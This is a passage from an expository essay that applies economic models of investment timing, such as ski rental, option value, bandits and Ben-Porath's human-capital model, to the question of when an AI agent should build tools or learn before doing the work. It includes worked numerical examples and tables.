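A single-number forecast can leave out information that would change the decision. *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice* (Kim and Fan, 2026) gives the example of skis that cost 1 a day to rent or 3 to buy, in a season that lasts one day with probability 80% and five days with probability 20%. The average season is 1.8 days, which suggests renting throughout, at an expected cost of 1.8. Renting for one day and buying if there is a second has a lower expected cost, 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6, and is also cheaper than buying at once for 3. It works because a skier who sees a second day knows that the season will last five.

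The option of buying tomorrow is easy to overlook. In *Learning-Augmented Ski Rental with Discrete Distributions*, Kang, Park and Fan (2025) have the skier update the probabilities each day and buy as soon as the expected remaining rent is at least the price. This works in Kim and Fan's example. But if the long season lasts 20 days instead of five, the expected rent on the first day is 0.8 + 0.2 × 20 = 4.8, so the skier buys at once for 3. Renting for a day and then deciding still has an expected cost of only 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.6.

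The test does find the cheapest policy when beliefs have a single peak and thin tails, as with a bell curve. The expected remaining rent then never rises as the season goes on, so the skier may as well decide on the first day. Agents often face the other kind of demand, where most requests are one-offs, a few turn into regular work, and a second request is strong evidence of more to come. *AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026) simulates this kind of demand with 60 tasks and a limit of three tools. The language models tested mostly waited for a repeat request when the choice was abstract, but not when they had to write and run scripts.

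In simulations with skis priced at 100 and seasons of up to 500 days, Kang and colleagues found that their rule cost 1.02 times the optimum when the skier's beliefs about the season's length were accurate. Errors in those beliefs raised the cost by 5.3% on average and by 18.7% at worst. These errors were fairly mild, though, and a skier who is wrongly certain that the season will be short could rent forever.

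Kim and Fan guard against this by choosing the day that the beliefs favour but never buying before day λB or after day B/λ. The cost then stays below 1 + 1/λ times the optimum even if the beliefs are worthless. Suppose the season is equally likely to last 2B/3 days or 2B days, and λ is 1/3. The skier buys just after day 2B/3 and pays 7B/6 on average, compared with 4B/3 under Kumar and colleagues' deterministic rule with the same λ. However, *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (2026) proves that a rule whose expected loss is only of order √B under correct beliefs must risk a loss of order B log B under bad ones.

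### When a worthwhile investment should wait

Businesses also gain by waiting to see what future conditions will be. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) describes a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 today. From next year, the price will be permanently either $150 or $50, with equal probability. The interest rate is 10%.

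If the firm builds now, it spends $800 on a factory whose expected revenue is worth $1,100 today, for a profit of $300. By the usual textbook rule, it should go ahead. If it waits a year and builds only if the price rises, it gets a factory worth $1,650 for $800, a gain of $850. Halving that gain, because the price has an even chance of rising, and discounting it by a year gives $386, or $86 more than building now.

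Waiting costs the firm $100 in revenue from the first year. It saves about $73 by paying for the factory a year later, and about $114 by avoiding building a factory whose widgets would sell for only $50. The $114 saving exists only because the firm can't get its money back. If it could return the factory for $800 after a bad year, it would lose nothing by building now. The firm must also be able to wait. If the offer expires today, building for a profit of $300 is better than not building at all. And if the factory cost less than $642, the lost year of revenue would outweigh the benefit of waiting.

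Avinash Dixit and Pindyck set out the general theory of this *option value* in a 1994 book. They show that greater uncertainty makes waiting more attractive even if the average stays the same. If the widget price were to become $175 or $25, building now would still be worth $300, but waiting would be worth $511.

The argument applies to tools because an agent cannot recover the tokens it spends on one. It applies much less to a rented processor, which the agent can give back. Suppose five files arrive today, and tomorrow the user's office decides whether to keep the old format. There is an even chance that it will, in which case 100 more files will follow. Otherwise, none will. Writing the program today saves an expected 55 × 2,900 − 40,000 = 119,500 tokens. Converting the five files by hand and writing the program tomorrow only if it is needed saves an expected 125,000. By waiting, the agent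 gives up 14,500 tokens of savings on today's files but avoids an even chance of wasting 40,000, which is an expected loss of 20,000. With seven files today, it would give up 20,300 by waiting, so it should write the program at once.

An agent can often do something useful while it waits to learn future demand. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) models a company that can adopt an AI system now, wait, or run a small pilot that builds its ability to use such systems. The pilot is better than waiting exactly when the expected value of that ability exceeds the pilot's cost. An agent converting the first few files by hand could similarly keep notes on unusual ones, if the notes would make it easier to write a conversion program later.

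### Trying something as an investment

Waiting is useful only if the agent will get the information it needs without having to act. An agent usually has to try an unfamiliar method to learn whether it works on its tasks, so uncertainty about the method is a reason to try it early.

*Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) describes the simplest case as a *bandit*, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options and learns about them only by using them. A safe option gives a reward of F_s at every step (F_s is unrelated to the fixed cost F). A risky option gives a reward of 1 every time if it is good and 0 if it is bad. It is good with probability ψ, which is smaller than F_s, and a single trial shows which it is.

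The trial costs F_s − ψ in expected payoff now. With probability ψ the agent discovers an option that is better by 1 − F_s, so the trial yields an expected ψ(1 − F_s) on each later step. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much each step counts relative to the one before. The later steps together then count as much as γ/(1 − γ) immediate ones, and the trial is worthwhile if

γ/(1 − γ) × ψ(1 − F_s) > F_s − ψ

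Suppose the direct route earns 0.6 per task, and an untested method has a 20% chance of earning 1 and otherwise earns nothing. Trying the method gives up an expected 0.4 on the current task and adds an expected 0.08 to each later task, so it takes five later tasks to make up the loss. A patient agent with γ = 0.95 counts the future as 19 tasks. Its expected gain is 19 × 0.08 = 1.52, so it should try the method even though the method will probably fail. An impatient agent with γ = 0.5 counts the future as one task and expects to gain only 0.08, so it should stay with the direct route. The two options are equally good at γ = 5/6, where the future counts as five tasks.

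If γ is the chance that another task follows, the second agent is impatient only because its work will probably end soon. Tannira and Bettencourt treat the bandit as one case of a general rule that compares the growth of a reward with the discount rate.

The *Gittins index* expresses the same result as a single number. It is the safe payoff at which the agent would be indifferent between the two options, and here it equals

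ψ / (1 − γ + γψ)

The index is 0.83 for the patient agent, well above the safe payoff of 0.6, and 0.33 for the impatient one. For an agent that cares only about the present step, the index is 0.2, the chance of success. As γ approaches 1, the index approaches 1, and the agent will try anything that has some chance of being better. This is partly because a trial in this model takes only one step and is conclusive. When a tool works on some tasks and fails on others, one result is weak evidence, and the agent must decide after each trial whether to continue.

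### When the worst-case and expected-value rules disagree

The break-even rule requires only the price of the tool and the extra cost of each task done by hand. It needs no assumptions about demand, yet it limits how much worse the agent can do than if it had known demand in advance. Minimising expected cost gives the lowest average cost if the agent has the right probabilities for future demand, but it guarantees nothing if they are wrong.

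The two approaches differ most clearly when past demand gives no clue to future demand. Suppose that after each file there is always a 90% chance of another. The agent should then always expect ten more files, counting the current one. That is too few for the program to save as many tokens as writing it uses, so the agent minimises expected token use by never writing it. The break-even rule has the agent write the program at the fourteenth file, even though it should still expect only ten more. On average, following the rule uses about 2,800 more tokens than never writing the program.

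If each file has a 95% chance of being followed by another, the expected number is 20 and the agent should write the program at once. This uses 40,000 tokens beyond the unavoidable 100 per file. Under the break-even rule, the agent converts the first 13 files by hand and writes the program only if a 14th arrives, which raises the average to about 48,800. But if the 95% estimate is wrong and only one file comes, writing the program at once uses 40,100 tokens on a job that would have taken 3,000 by hand.

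The break-even rule therefore suits an agent that meets a new kind of request with no record of similar ones. With a long record from the same user, that much caution is wasteful. In between, Kim and Fan's limits on the buying day let the agent use its beliefs about future demand without relying on them entirely. The size of the investment also matters, which a ratio ignores. Using twice the necessary resources may be trivial for a 40,000-token program but not for a month of training.

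## How long to learn before producing

With a conversion program, an agent only has to decide whether to write it. Practice and training can last an hour or a month, so the agent also has to decide when to stop.

A small invented example illustrates the choice. An agent has T hours for a certain kind of work. It starts out producing one unit an hour, and each hour of learning raises that rate by g. It produces nothing while it learns. If it learns for t hours and works for the rest, its output is

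(T − t)(1 + gt)

Another hour of learning costs the 1 + gt units that the agent would have produced in that hour, and adds g units to each of the T − t hours that remain. The agent should stop learning when the cost and the gain are equal, which happens at

t* = (T − 1/g) / 2

If g is 0.1 and T is 40, the agent should learn for 15 hours. It then works for 25 hours at 2.5 units an hour and produces 62.5 units, compared with 40 if it had started work at once.

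| Hours available | Hours of learning | Output | Output without learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 5 | 22.5 | 20 |
| 40 | 15 | 62.5 | 40 |
| 100 | 45 | 302.5 | 100 |

Learning is worthwhile only if gT is greater than 1, which for this agent means having more than ten hours in total. As T grows, the best share of time to spend learning rises towards a half. An agent that is already good at the work should stop learning sooner. If it starts at two units an hour and still gains 0.1 units an hour for each hour of learning, it should spend ten of its 40 hours learning instead of 15.

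The agent does all its learning first, because an agent that works for an hour and then learns for an hour would produce more by learning in the first hour and working in the second. The example assumes that extra output is always useful, whereas an agent with a goal of fixed size would aim to finish sooner.

### Ben-Porath's model

Economists call the knowledge and abilities that make a person productive *human capital*. *The Production of Human Capital and the Life Cycle of Earnings* (Ben-Porath, 1967) introduced the standard model of when people should acquire it.

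A person has a stock of human capital, K, and each unit earns w a year when the person uses it for work. The person can put a fraction s of the stock into learning instead, together with purchased inputs D, which could be anything from tuition to vitamin pills. These produce new human capital at the rate

Q = β₀ × (sK)^β₁ × D^β₂

Here β₀ measures how well the person learns. The exponents β₁ and β₂ add up to less than 1, so doubling both inputs produces less than twice as much new human capital. The existing stock wears away at a rate δ, so K changes by Q − δK a year. The person can borrow and lend at an interest rate r, and aims to maximise the present value of earnings, minus the cost of learning, up to a known final date T.

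One more unit of human capital at time t brings in w a year, shrinks at the rate δ and stops earning at T. Its value is

P = w/(r + δ) × (1 − e^(−(r + δ)(T − t)))

Suppose w is $1,000, and r and δ are both 5%. The unit is worth about $9,800 with 40 years to go, $8,600 with 20, $6,300 with ten and $950 with one. The final date hardly matters to a young person but matters more and more as it approaches.

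Each year, people in the model keep learning until the next unit of human capital would cost as much as it is worth. Each unit costs more when they learn more in a single year, so they add less each year as the value of a unit falls, and they add nothing at T.

Young people have little human capital and many years in which to use what they acquire. Even if they spend all their time learning, they can't acquire as much as they would like, so they don't work at all. What they learn now also makes later learning easier, which gives them another reason to learn. Once they have enough human capital, they start working while still learning part-time, and they spend less and less of their time learning. Their earnings rise more slowly each year and eventually fall if new learning no longer replaces the human capital that wears away. Their capacity to earn starts to decline before their earnings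 peak, because for a while they make up for the decline by spending less time learning and more time working.

Ben-Porath's model assumes that human capital makes a person better at working and at learning in the same proportion. The agent with 40 hours, by contrast, learns at the same speed however good it becomes. If its rate of work instead grew by 10% an hour, compounding as it learned, it should spend 30 hours learning and would produce about 201 units. So it matters a great deal whether an investment also makes further investment easier. A conversion program makes an agent faster at converting files but no better at writing programs. Good debugging tools might help with both.

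*The Production of Human Capital over Time* (Ben-Porath, 1970) later tested the assumption using Jacob Mincer's estimates of what American men invested in on-the-job training. If the assumption holds, the percentage by which investment falls each year should itself grow at about the interest rate. It grew by nearly 30% a year for men with only elementary schooling and by a little under 20% for college graduates, above the returns of 19.3% and 11.5% that Mincer had estimated for these groups. The decline also accelerated more sharply than predicted after the age of about 35. Ben-Porath tentatively rejected the assumption, although Mincer had inferred the training figures from earnings rather than measuring them directly. If experience makes people better at their jobs than at learning, they have another reason to learn less as they advance, because they give up more earnings for each hour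 of learning.

### Do people learn more when they have longer to use it?

Pension reforms provide a fairly clean test of whether people train more when they have longer left to work, because they lengthen some people's careers and not others'. A 1999 German reform closed a route to retirement at 60 for women born after 1951, most of whom then had to wait until 63. *Working life and human capital investment* (Fürstenau, Gohl and colleagues, 2023) compared women born on either side of the cut-off. The reform raised participation in job training by 4.4 percentage points, or 28.8%.

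In an earlier version of the study, Gohl, Haan and colleagues (2021) found no such effect on courses unrelated to work, such as music or cooking. This suggests that the women were responding to their longer careers rather than becoming keener on courses in general. Participation in job training rose by about 13 percentage points among women with a college degree and did not change significantly among women without one.

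Chinetti (2022) found that an Italian reform also led people to train more, and that employer sponsorship did not explain the increase. *The effects of pension rights and retirement age on training participation* reports a similar response among men in the Dutch public sector, but only in large organisations. How long a worker expects to keep working may therefore have little effect on training where the employer offers few courses or, as in Gary Becker's theory of training, decides whether to pay for them.

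A shorter horizon has the opposite effect. *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) studied people at risk of Huntington disease, an inherited disorder that shortens life. Among people who started with the same risk, those who carried the mutation completed less education and job training. A 10% shorter life expectancy was associated with about 10% less demand for college.

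It is less clear whether longer lives caused the long historical rise in schooling. Hazan (2009), in *Longevity and Lifetime Labor Supply*, argued that in a version of Ben-Porath's model they could have caused it only if people also worked more over their lifetimes. American men born between 1840 and 1970 did not. Cervellati and Sunde (2013), in *Life Expectancy, Schooling, and Lifetime Labor Supply*, replied that an increase in lifetime work is neither necessary nor sufficient. In their version, the chance of survival varies with age, and better survival during the working years is crucial. Expected total working hours don't show how likely people are to be alive when their schooling would pay off.

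The time people have left in their careers only partly explains how much they train. According to the OECD's *Staying in the game* (2025), only a third of people aged 60 to 65 took part in training in 2023, compared with over half of those aged 25 to 44. Older people have less time to benefit, but adults also pass up training whose returns greatly exceed its cost. They may underestimate the benefits or face other obstacles.

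Some learning also takes no time away from work. In *learning-by-doing* models, people become more productive by working. *Learning by Doing and Ben-Porath* (Blandin, 2018) shows that these models and Ben-Porath's predict different patterns of earnings growth. In Ben-Porath's model, differences in workers' earnings growth should disappear with age, as everyone stops investing. Learning-by-doing models don't predict this, because learning continues throughout a career.

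A language model with fixed weights learns by doing only if something records what it finds, as the notes did in Lin and colleagues' experiment. Such notes can replace much of the separate learning. If the agent with 40 hours gains 0.05 units an hour while it works, half its rate when it only learns, it should spend just under seven hours on separate learning instead of 15. If it learns three-quarters as fast while working as when it only learns, it should start work at once.

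### Waiting while the reward grows faster than the discount

Tannira and Bettencourt derive a general rule for when to stop waiting for a reward. The reward may grow over time, but each delay also makes it count for less, because the agent is impatient or may never collect it. The value of waiting is therefore the reward's size when collected, multiplied by a discount. This value rises while the reward's percentage growth rate exceeds the discount rate, so the agent should wait until the two rates are equal and then collect.

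Suppose a reward starts at zero and grows by one unit an hour, and the discount rate is 5% an hour. After ten hours, the next unit increases the reward by 10%, so the agent should keep waiting. After 20 hours, the next unit adds 5%, and the agent should collect. If the reward instead grows by a constant percentage, the agent should either take it immediately or wait as long as it can.

With a fixed horizon, the approaching end takes the place of the discount rate. When the agent in the first example has 25 hours left, another hour of learning uses 4% of that time and raises its rate of work from 2.5 to 2.6 units, also 4%, so it should start work then.

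Tannira and Bettencourt use the rule to determine how much physical capital an economy should build up. They apply it to a standard economic model in which people divide output between consumption and new capital. In the long run, people should stop adding to the stock when the return on the last unit equals the discount rate plus the depreciation rate. If the discount rate is 5% a year and machines lose 10% of their value a year, the last machine has to yield 15%. Depreciation raises the required return just as impatience does. Ben-Porath found the same for people, who learn less when the depreciation rate δ is higher, exactly as they do when the interest rate is higher.

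Animals face a similar choice between growing and reproducing. A larger body can produce more surplus energy, so energy spent on growth now can mean more offspring later. But the animal may die before it reproduces, and in a growing population, later offspring make up a smaller share of the total. The discount rate, d, is therefore the death rate plus the population's growth rate.

If the number of offspring is proportional to the energy spent on them, the animal should only grow at first, and only reproduce afterwards. It should switch when an extra unit of body mass adds energy at the rate d. Tannira and Bettencourt use a growth model in which an animal of mass m has a surplus of a × m^(3/4) − b × m, where a and b are constants. The best adult mass is then

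m* = [3a / (4(b + d))]^4

The fourth power makes size very sensitive to risk. If b + d rises by 10%, the best adult mass falls by about a third.

When young and adult animals die at different rates, only the death rate before maturity affects how long an animal should wait to mature, because adult deaths reduce the value of maturing early and late in the same proportion. Likewise, an agent that prepares before producing anything should pay particular attention to the risk of losing the job during preparation, for instance because a user sees no results and cancels it.

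### Abrupt and gradual switches

The animal switches abruptly from growth to reproduction because every unit of energy spent on offspring has the same value. Whichever use has the better return, even by a little, should get all the energy. But in a large clutch, each offspring may be less likely to survive. The first few are then worth more than the last few, and the animal does better to grow and reproduce at the same time.

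Tannira and Bettencourt also give a simple example of an agent that can either use a stock or reinvest it. Whatever it reinvests is multiplied by A each period, and a reward one period later counts γ times as much. If the reward is proportional to the amount used, the agent should use everything at once when γA is below 1 and keep reinvesting when it is above 1. With γ at 0.95, the agent should use the whole stock now if the return is 4% a period, but never use any of it if the return is 10%. In the 10% case, the agent would start producing only if there were an end date or the return fell.

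If the reward is instead the logarithm of the amount used, each additional unit is worth less than the one before. The agent should then use 5% of the stock in every period, whatever the return. The stock grows by 4.5% a period at the higher return and shrinks by 1.2% at the lower one.

In Ben-Porath's model, people switch gradually for a different reason: the more they try to learn in a year, the more each unit costs. With a constant cost, they would learn full-time until a certain date and then work full-time. Ben-Porath works this out for a person who buys no inputs, loses no human capital and can add a fraction β₀ to it in a year of full-time learning. The date is

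t* = T + (1/r) × ln(1 − r/β₀)

If β₀ is 10% and the interest rate is 5%, t* is about 14 years before the end of a career, so someone who retires at 65 should study until 51. Actual careers don't look like this, so Ben-Porath assumed rising costs.

An AI agent may mix learning with work for either of two reasons. A user may need a few converted files today, so the agent produces some before it has finished preparing. Or the agent may learn from unusual files that arrive one or two a day, so it can't do all its learning at the start, however valuable that would be.

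### Sessions that end and models that are replaced

An AI agent rarely knows how long it has. Suppose the agent whose output rises by 0.1 units an hour for each hour of learning is in a session that ends at a constant rate of 5% an hour. It should learn until another hour would raise its rate of work by only 5%. It reaches that point after ten hours, when it can produce two units an hour. Its expected output under this plan is about 24.3 units, compared with 20 if it starts work at once.

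If a session is certain to last 20 hours, the agent should spend only five of them learning. It should learn for longer if the session lasts 20 hours on average but has a constant risk of ending, because it can then expect another 20 hours however long it has already run. In the fixed session, the remaining time shrinks with every hour.

Now suppose that the operator may also replace the model, at a rate of 3% an hour, and that the agent's learning is then lost. The agent must avoid both risks to benefit from what it learns. The chances of avoiding each one multiply, so the two rates add to give a discount rate of 8% an hour. The agent should now stop learning once it can produce 1.25 units an hour, which takes only two and a half hours. At a combined rate of 10% or more, it should start producing immediately.

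An agent can remove one of these risks by saving what it learns. If the work continues in a new session that can load the agent's scripts and notes, only the 3% risk of replacement remains, and the agent should be willing to spend about 23 hours learning. That risk also falls if the replacement model can use the same files. Ordinary code is more likely to remain useful after the change than notes tailored to one model's behavior.

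A new model can also make a tool obsolete by doing the task in so few tokens that the tool no longer saves much. This is a form of depreciation, even though the task remains. Suppose the conversion program saves 2,900 tokens a file on two files a month, or 5,800 tokens a month. If changes to the file format end the saving at a rate of 5% a month, the program's expected savings are 5,800/0.05 = 116,000 tokens, well above the 40,000 it takes to write. If a model that doesn't need the program could also arrive, at a rate of 10% a month, the expected savings fall to 5,800/0.15, or about 38,700 tokens, and the agent should keep converting files by hand.

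The agent may not know these rates. Tannira and Bettencourt show that uncertainty about a risk makes the average discount rate fall as the delay lengthens, because high-risk sessions tend to end early. Suppose the rate at which sessions end is exponentially distributed across sessions, with a mean of 5% an hour. A session still running after 20 hours is probably one of the safer ones, and its expected rate is 2.5%. The agent may then have good reason to make an investment it was right to reject at the start.

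An observer can't tell from the agent's choice alone which of these considerations led to it. Tannira and Bettencourt point out that slower growth in rewards has the same effect on behaviour as faster discounting. An agent that stops learning early may expect an interruption, or it may expect little benefit from further learning.

Ben-Porath's fixed rate of depreciation is also a simplification, and he noted that the rate might depend on how people use their abilities. *Age and Cognitive Skills* (Hanushek, Kinne and colleagues, 2024) examined German adults who took the same kind of literacy and numeracy test twice, about three and a half years apart. Average scores rose into people's forties, then fell only among those who used these abilities less than average at work and at home. Comparisons of different age groups at a single date had suggested a decline from the thirties or earlier, but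 they mix the effects of age with differences between generations. The study does not establish that use prevents the decline, since people who read and calculate a lot may differ in other ways.

An agent's script loses value when the file formats, software or requests around it change, not because it goes unused. Regular use can still help, because a failed run may show that the script needs repair.

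## How the best investment grows with the size of the goal

The agent with 40 hours had to produce as much as it could in that time. Other agents have a fixed amount of work to finish quickly, and how long they should spend preparing depends on how much work there is.

Let W be the *goal size*, the number of hours the goal would take by the direct route. As before, t hours of investment raise the agent's speed from 1 to 1 + gt. If the agent invests first and then works, it finishes after

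t + W/(1 + gt)

hours. The model is only an illustration, since real investments rarely add to an agent's speed so evenly.

More investment is worthwhile as long as each hour of it takes more than an hour off the work still to come. At the very start, each hour takes off about gW hours, so an agent should invest nothing if gW is 1 or less. Above that threshold, the best investment is

t* = (√(gW) − 1)/g

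If g is 0.1, the threshold is a goal of ten hours.

| Goal size (hours) | Hours of investment | Hours until finished |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 40 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 90 | 190 |
| 100,000 | 990 | 1,990 |

For large goals, the best investment grows roughly with the square root of the goal. The agent spends nearly half its time investing, but that time is tiny compared with the working time it saves. An agent with a fixed 30 hours would follow the same plan as the agent in the second row, learning for ten hours and then producing 40 units.

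Investing too much is harder to correct than investing too little. An agent that mistakes a 40-hour goal for a 1,000-hour one invests for 90 hours and finishes after 94 hours instead of 30. An agent that makes the opposite mistake invests for 10 hours, works for 20, and finds 960 hours' worth of work left. It can then resume investing and finish after about 206 hours in total, only 16 hours later than if it had known the goal's size from the start.

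### Investments that speed up further investment

Some investments compound, as when an agent's tools help it to build better tools. If its speed grows as e^(gt), the best investment is

t* = ln(gW)/g

The threshold is still gW = 1, but above it the investment grows only with the logarithm of the goal. When g is 0.1, each hour of investment cuts the remaining work by about 10%. This saves more than an hour as long as more than ten hours of work remain, so the agent always stops investing when ten hours (1/g) are left. *On Optimality Conditions in Control Theory* (2016) gives a similar example, in which an economy with a fixed end date stops investing a set time before the end.

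Other investments bring diminishing returns. Suppose the speed is (1 + gt)^a, where a is between 0 and 1. The best investment is then

t* = ((agW)^(1/(1 + a)) − 1)/g

and the threshold rises to gW = 1/a. With g at 0.1 and a at 1/2, the agent should invest nothing in a goal of 20 hours or less.

| Goal size (hours) | Compounding: investment | Compounding: finished | Diminishing: investment | Diminishing: finished |
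|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 40 | 13.9 | 23.9 | 5.9 | 37.6 |
| 1,000 | 46.1 | 56.1 | 125.7 | 397.2 |
| 100,000 | 92.1 | 102.1 | 2,914 | 8,762 |

With compounding, a goal ten times as large needs only 23 more hours of investment. Diminishing returns reduce the best investment for the 40-hour goal but increase it for the 1,000-hour goal, from 90 hours to 126, because the agent is still so slow after 90 hours that further improvement would save a lot of time on the remaining work.

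Machines that build copies of themselves are an extreme case of compounding. In *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems*, Hall considers a population of hypothetical machines that doubles every generation and can switch from copying themselves to a fixed task at any time. They should switch when their total size reaches 69% of the size of the task. This is the compounding rule with g = ln 2 ≈ 0.69 per generation.

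In Hall's example, a microscopic robot arm has to build an assembly-line system of two trillion atoms. One arm working alone would need more than 600 years. If every arm instead copies itself once per generation for 17 generations of about 28 hours each, the resulting 131,072 arms can build the system in another 42 hours, for a total of 21 and a half days.

The machines may copy themselves and build the product at different rates, so *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) multiplies the 69% by the ratio of the copying rate to the building rate. Robots that copy themselves twice as fast as they build the product should multiply until their total volume is about 139% of the product's.

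The same formula applies when technology improves while the agent simply waits. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, asks when to launch a probe to another star if top speeds keep growing by 4.72% a year, the average rate from an 1804 steam locomotive to the Voyager 1 spacecraft. If the journey would take 100 years at today's speed, the best plan is to wait 33 years and arrive 55 years from now. If it would take less than about 22 years, gW is below 1 and the probe should leave at once.

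### Investments that come in lumps

Many tools, such as a conversion program, are useless until they are complete. Suppose an agent can do W hours of work by hand, spend 5 hours on a script that halves the work, or spend 100 hours on a platform that reduces it to a tenth. The total times are W, 5 + W/2 and 100 + W/10 hours. Working by hand is fastest when W is up to 10, the script is fastest between 10 and 237.5, and the platform is fastest above that.

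The agent's behaviour therefore changes in jumps. It invests 5 hours for a 230-hour goal and 100 hours for a 245-hour goal, although it finishes both in about the same time (120 and 124.5 hours). An observer might think the agent had acquired a new aim, when the task is only slightly larger. Without the script, the platform would be worth building for any goal above 111 hours, so the option of a tool that is quick to build can raise the goal size at which a slower one is worth building.

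*Cookie Clicker* (Demaine, Ito et al., 2018) analyses investments that come in discrete units, using an online game where players spend cookies on items that produce more cookies. The aim is to reach M cookies as soon as possible. Players invest the product itself, whereas the agent with the script invests only time. The fastest strategy still has the same two phases. The player first buys items, each as soon as they have enough cookies for it, and then stops buying and waits.

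Suppose the player makes G cookies a second, and an item costs y and adds x to that rate. Saving up for the item takes y/G seconds, and making M cookies afterwards takes M/(G + x). The purchase is worthwhile if the sum is no more than M/G, the time needed without it. This simplifies to

M/y ≥ 1 + G/x

For one item at a fixed price, Demaine and colleagues estimate the total time at roughly (y/x) × (ln(M/y) + 1), which grows with the logarithm of the goal. The approximation leaves out the wait for the first item, which can be long.

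In one of their examples, the player starts at one cookie a second and needs 60,000. A small item costs 72 cookies and adds 10 a second, while a large one costs 700 and adds 100. The large item is slightly better value, but buying it first would mean saving for 700 seconds. It is faster to buy 161 small items and then switch to large ones. The player then reaches the goal in about 130 seconds, including 72 spent waiting for the first item. A goal 100 times as large would take only about half a minute longer.

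Choosing the item with the best value for money can be a serious mistake. Suppose the goal is 10,000 cookies, and the player can buy an item that costs 10 and adds 1 cookie per second or an item that costs 9,999 and adds 10,000 per second. Saving for the second item takes 9,999 seconds, by which time the player has almost reached the goal anyway. Demaine and colleagues recommend choosing the item with the lowest sum of the time it takes to repay its price (y/x) and the time needed to save for it (y/G). If prices rise with each purchase, as they do in the real game, this rule comes close to the best possible time for large goals. Finding the exact optimum is NP-hard in several versions of the game, so no known method is fast on every large case.

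### Deadlines and limits on capability

A deadline, like a limited token budget, can make investment necessary. With g at 0.1 and constant returns, the 40-hour goal takes at least 30 hours. If the deadline is 50 hours away, the agent can succeed with or without investing first. If it is 35 hours away, the agent can't finish by doing the task directly and has to invest for between about 2 and 23 hours first. If it is less than 30 hours away, no amount of investment is enough, and the agent should ask for more time or a smaller goal.

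Deadlines also rule out large investments. An agent with 100 hours or less can't use the platform, because it would still be building it when time ran out. In 100 hours, it can complete at most 190 hours' worth of work, by writing the script first.

If capability has an upper limit, investment stops growing with the goal once the agent reaches that limit. Suppose the agent can't exceed a speed of 4, which takes 30 hours of investment to reach. The limit makes no difference for goals of up to 160 hours, and for any larger goal the agent invests 30 hours. A goal of 100,000 hours then takes 25,030 hours, instead of 1,990 without the limit, and the investment is about a thousandth of the total.

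An agent that gradually approaches a limit on its capability should stop improving a little earlier than one without a limit, because each improvement helps less close to the limit. Heller finds this for a probe to Alpha Centauri, whose journey must take at least 4.3 years because nothing travels faster than light. In the example with a 100-year journey, the limit shortens the best wait from 33.1 years to 32.8. The effect is small because the probe would leave at only a fifth of the speed of light.

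Distance can slow growth well before any such limit. *Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms* (Abdel-Rahman, Cameron and colleagues, 2022) calculates how long robots would need to assemble a cube from small blocks. When the side of a large cube doubles, a single robot takes about 16 times as long, because there are eight times as many blocks and each has further to travel. If the robot first builds copies of itself, in numbers proportional to the cube's side, the factor falls to eight. If it also builds larger robots, which can carry many blocks on each trip, the factor falls to four. Even then, the time grows far faster than the logarithm in Hall's model, where the machines spend no time travelling.

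### Targets other than a quantity of output

In a second version of the cookie problem, the player has to reach a certain rate of production instead of a certain number of cookies. The player buys items until the end, with no waiting phase. Similarly, an agent whose goal is a level of capability should keep investing until it reaches that level, without switching to production first.

Economists studied a similar target in the 1960s. In *Optimal paths of capital accumulation under the minimum time objective*, Kurz (1965) asks how a two-sector economy can reach its path of fastest balanced growth in the least time. The target is a growth path rather than a final amount of goods.

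*The minimal-time growth problem and 'very strong' turnpike theorem* (Panek, 2021) studies how an economy can reach a target quantity of each of many products as fast as possible. One mix of products, the *turnpike*, lets all of them grow together at the highest possible rate. If the fastest route reaches this mix before the end, it keeps to it in every later period except possibly the last, provided the target's proportions are not too different. The economy does not need to match its target's proportions along the way. By analogy, an agent with a large and varied goal might build whatever improves its capability fastest and leave specialised tools until late.

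### Opposition, side effects and uncertain returns

Nothing in the fixed-goal model reacts to what the agent does. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proves that extra options can't worsen the best result available to an agent if acquiring them takes no time or resources and leaves its existing options unchanged. Real resources seldom meet these conditions, because acquiring them takes time and may change the environment or provoke a response.

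Suppose each hour of investment leads to another hour spent answering objections. With g at 0.1, the ten-hour investment that was best before no longer saves any time on the 40-hour goal, because investment and objections take 20 hours and the work takes another 20. The best investment falls to about four hours, and investing saves time only on goals longer than 20 hours, up from 10.

The model also includes only the agent's own time. A platform might slow down a computer that other people are using, and the agent would still appear to have saved time. Adding those people's lost hours to the time spent on investment has the same effect as adding the hours spent on objections.

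The agent may not know g either. Suppose g is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2. The agent with the 40-hour goal should then plan to invest for five hours, and it will finish after 35 hours on average. If it knew that g was 0.1, the average of the two values, it would invest for ten hours and finish after 30. If the agent can tell after one hour of investment which value is right, it can stop investing when g is 0 and continue when g is 0.2, which lowers the average to about 32 hours.

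Chance can also affect the results of the work. Yang (2025), in *Minimum-Time Stochastic Optimal Control Problems Under Mean Constraints*, looks for the fastest way to reach a target under this uncertainty and finds that, in linear problems, the best control is again all-or-nothing. But the model counts the target as reached once the average outcome reaches it, when many individual attempts may still fall short. A fund manager might accept that, but a user who needs one particular job finished would not.

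Errors in the growth rate g matter most near the threshold. Heller warns that small changes in the assumed rate dramatically change the result. An earlier calculation by Kennedy assumed that speeds grow by 1.4% a year. At that rate, a probe facing a 50-year journey should leave immediately, but at 4.72% a year it should wait 18 years.

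## Building a capability, finding one or paying for one

So far, the agent has written every tool itself. But someone else may already have written a file-conversion program, which the agent could look for in a shared library. It could also pay a service to convert each file, or hand the files to a cheaper model with instructions.

Economists call this kind of choice *make or buy*. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why firms exist when a manager could buy every piece of work on the market. He answered that using the market has costs. A buyer has to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each purchase, and can't say far in advance exactly what work will be needed. An employer avoids much of this with a single contract, under which an employee follows instructions within agreed limits. But running a firm also has costs, which Coase expected to rise as the firm grows. A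 firm therefore expands until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as making it on the market.

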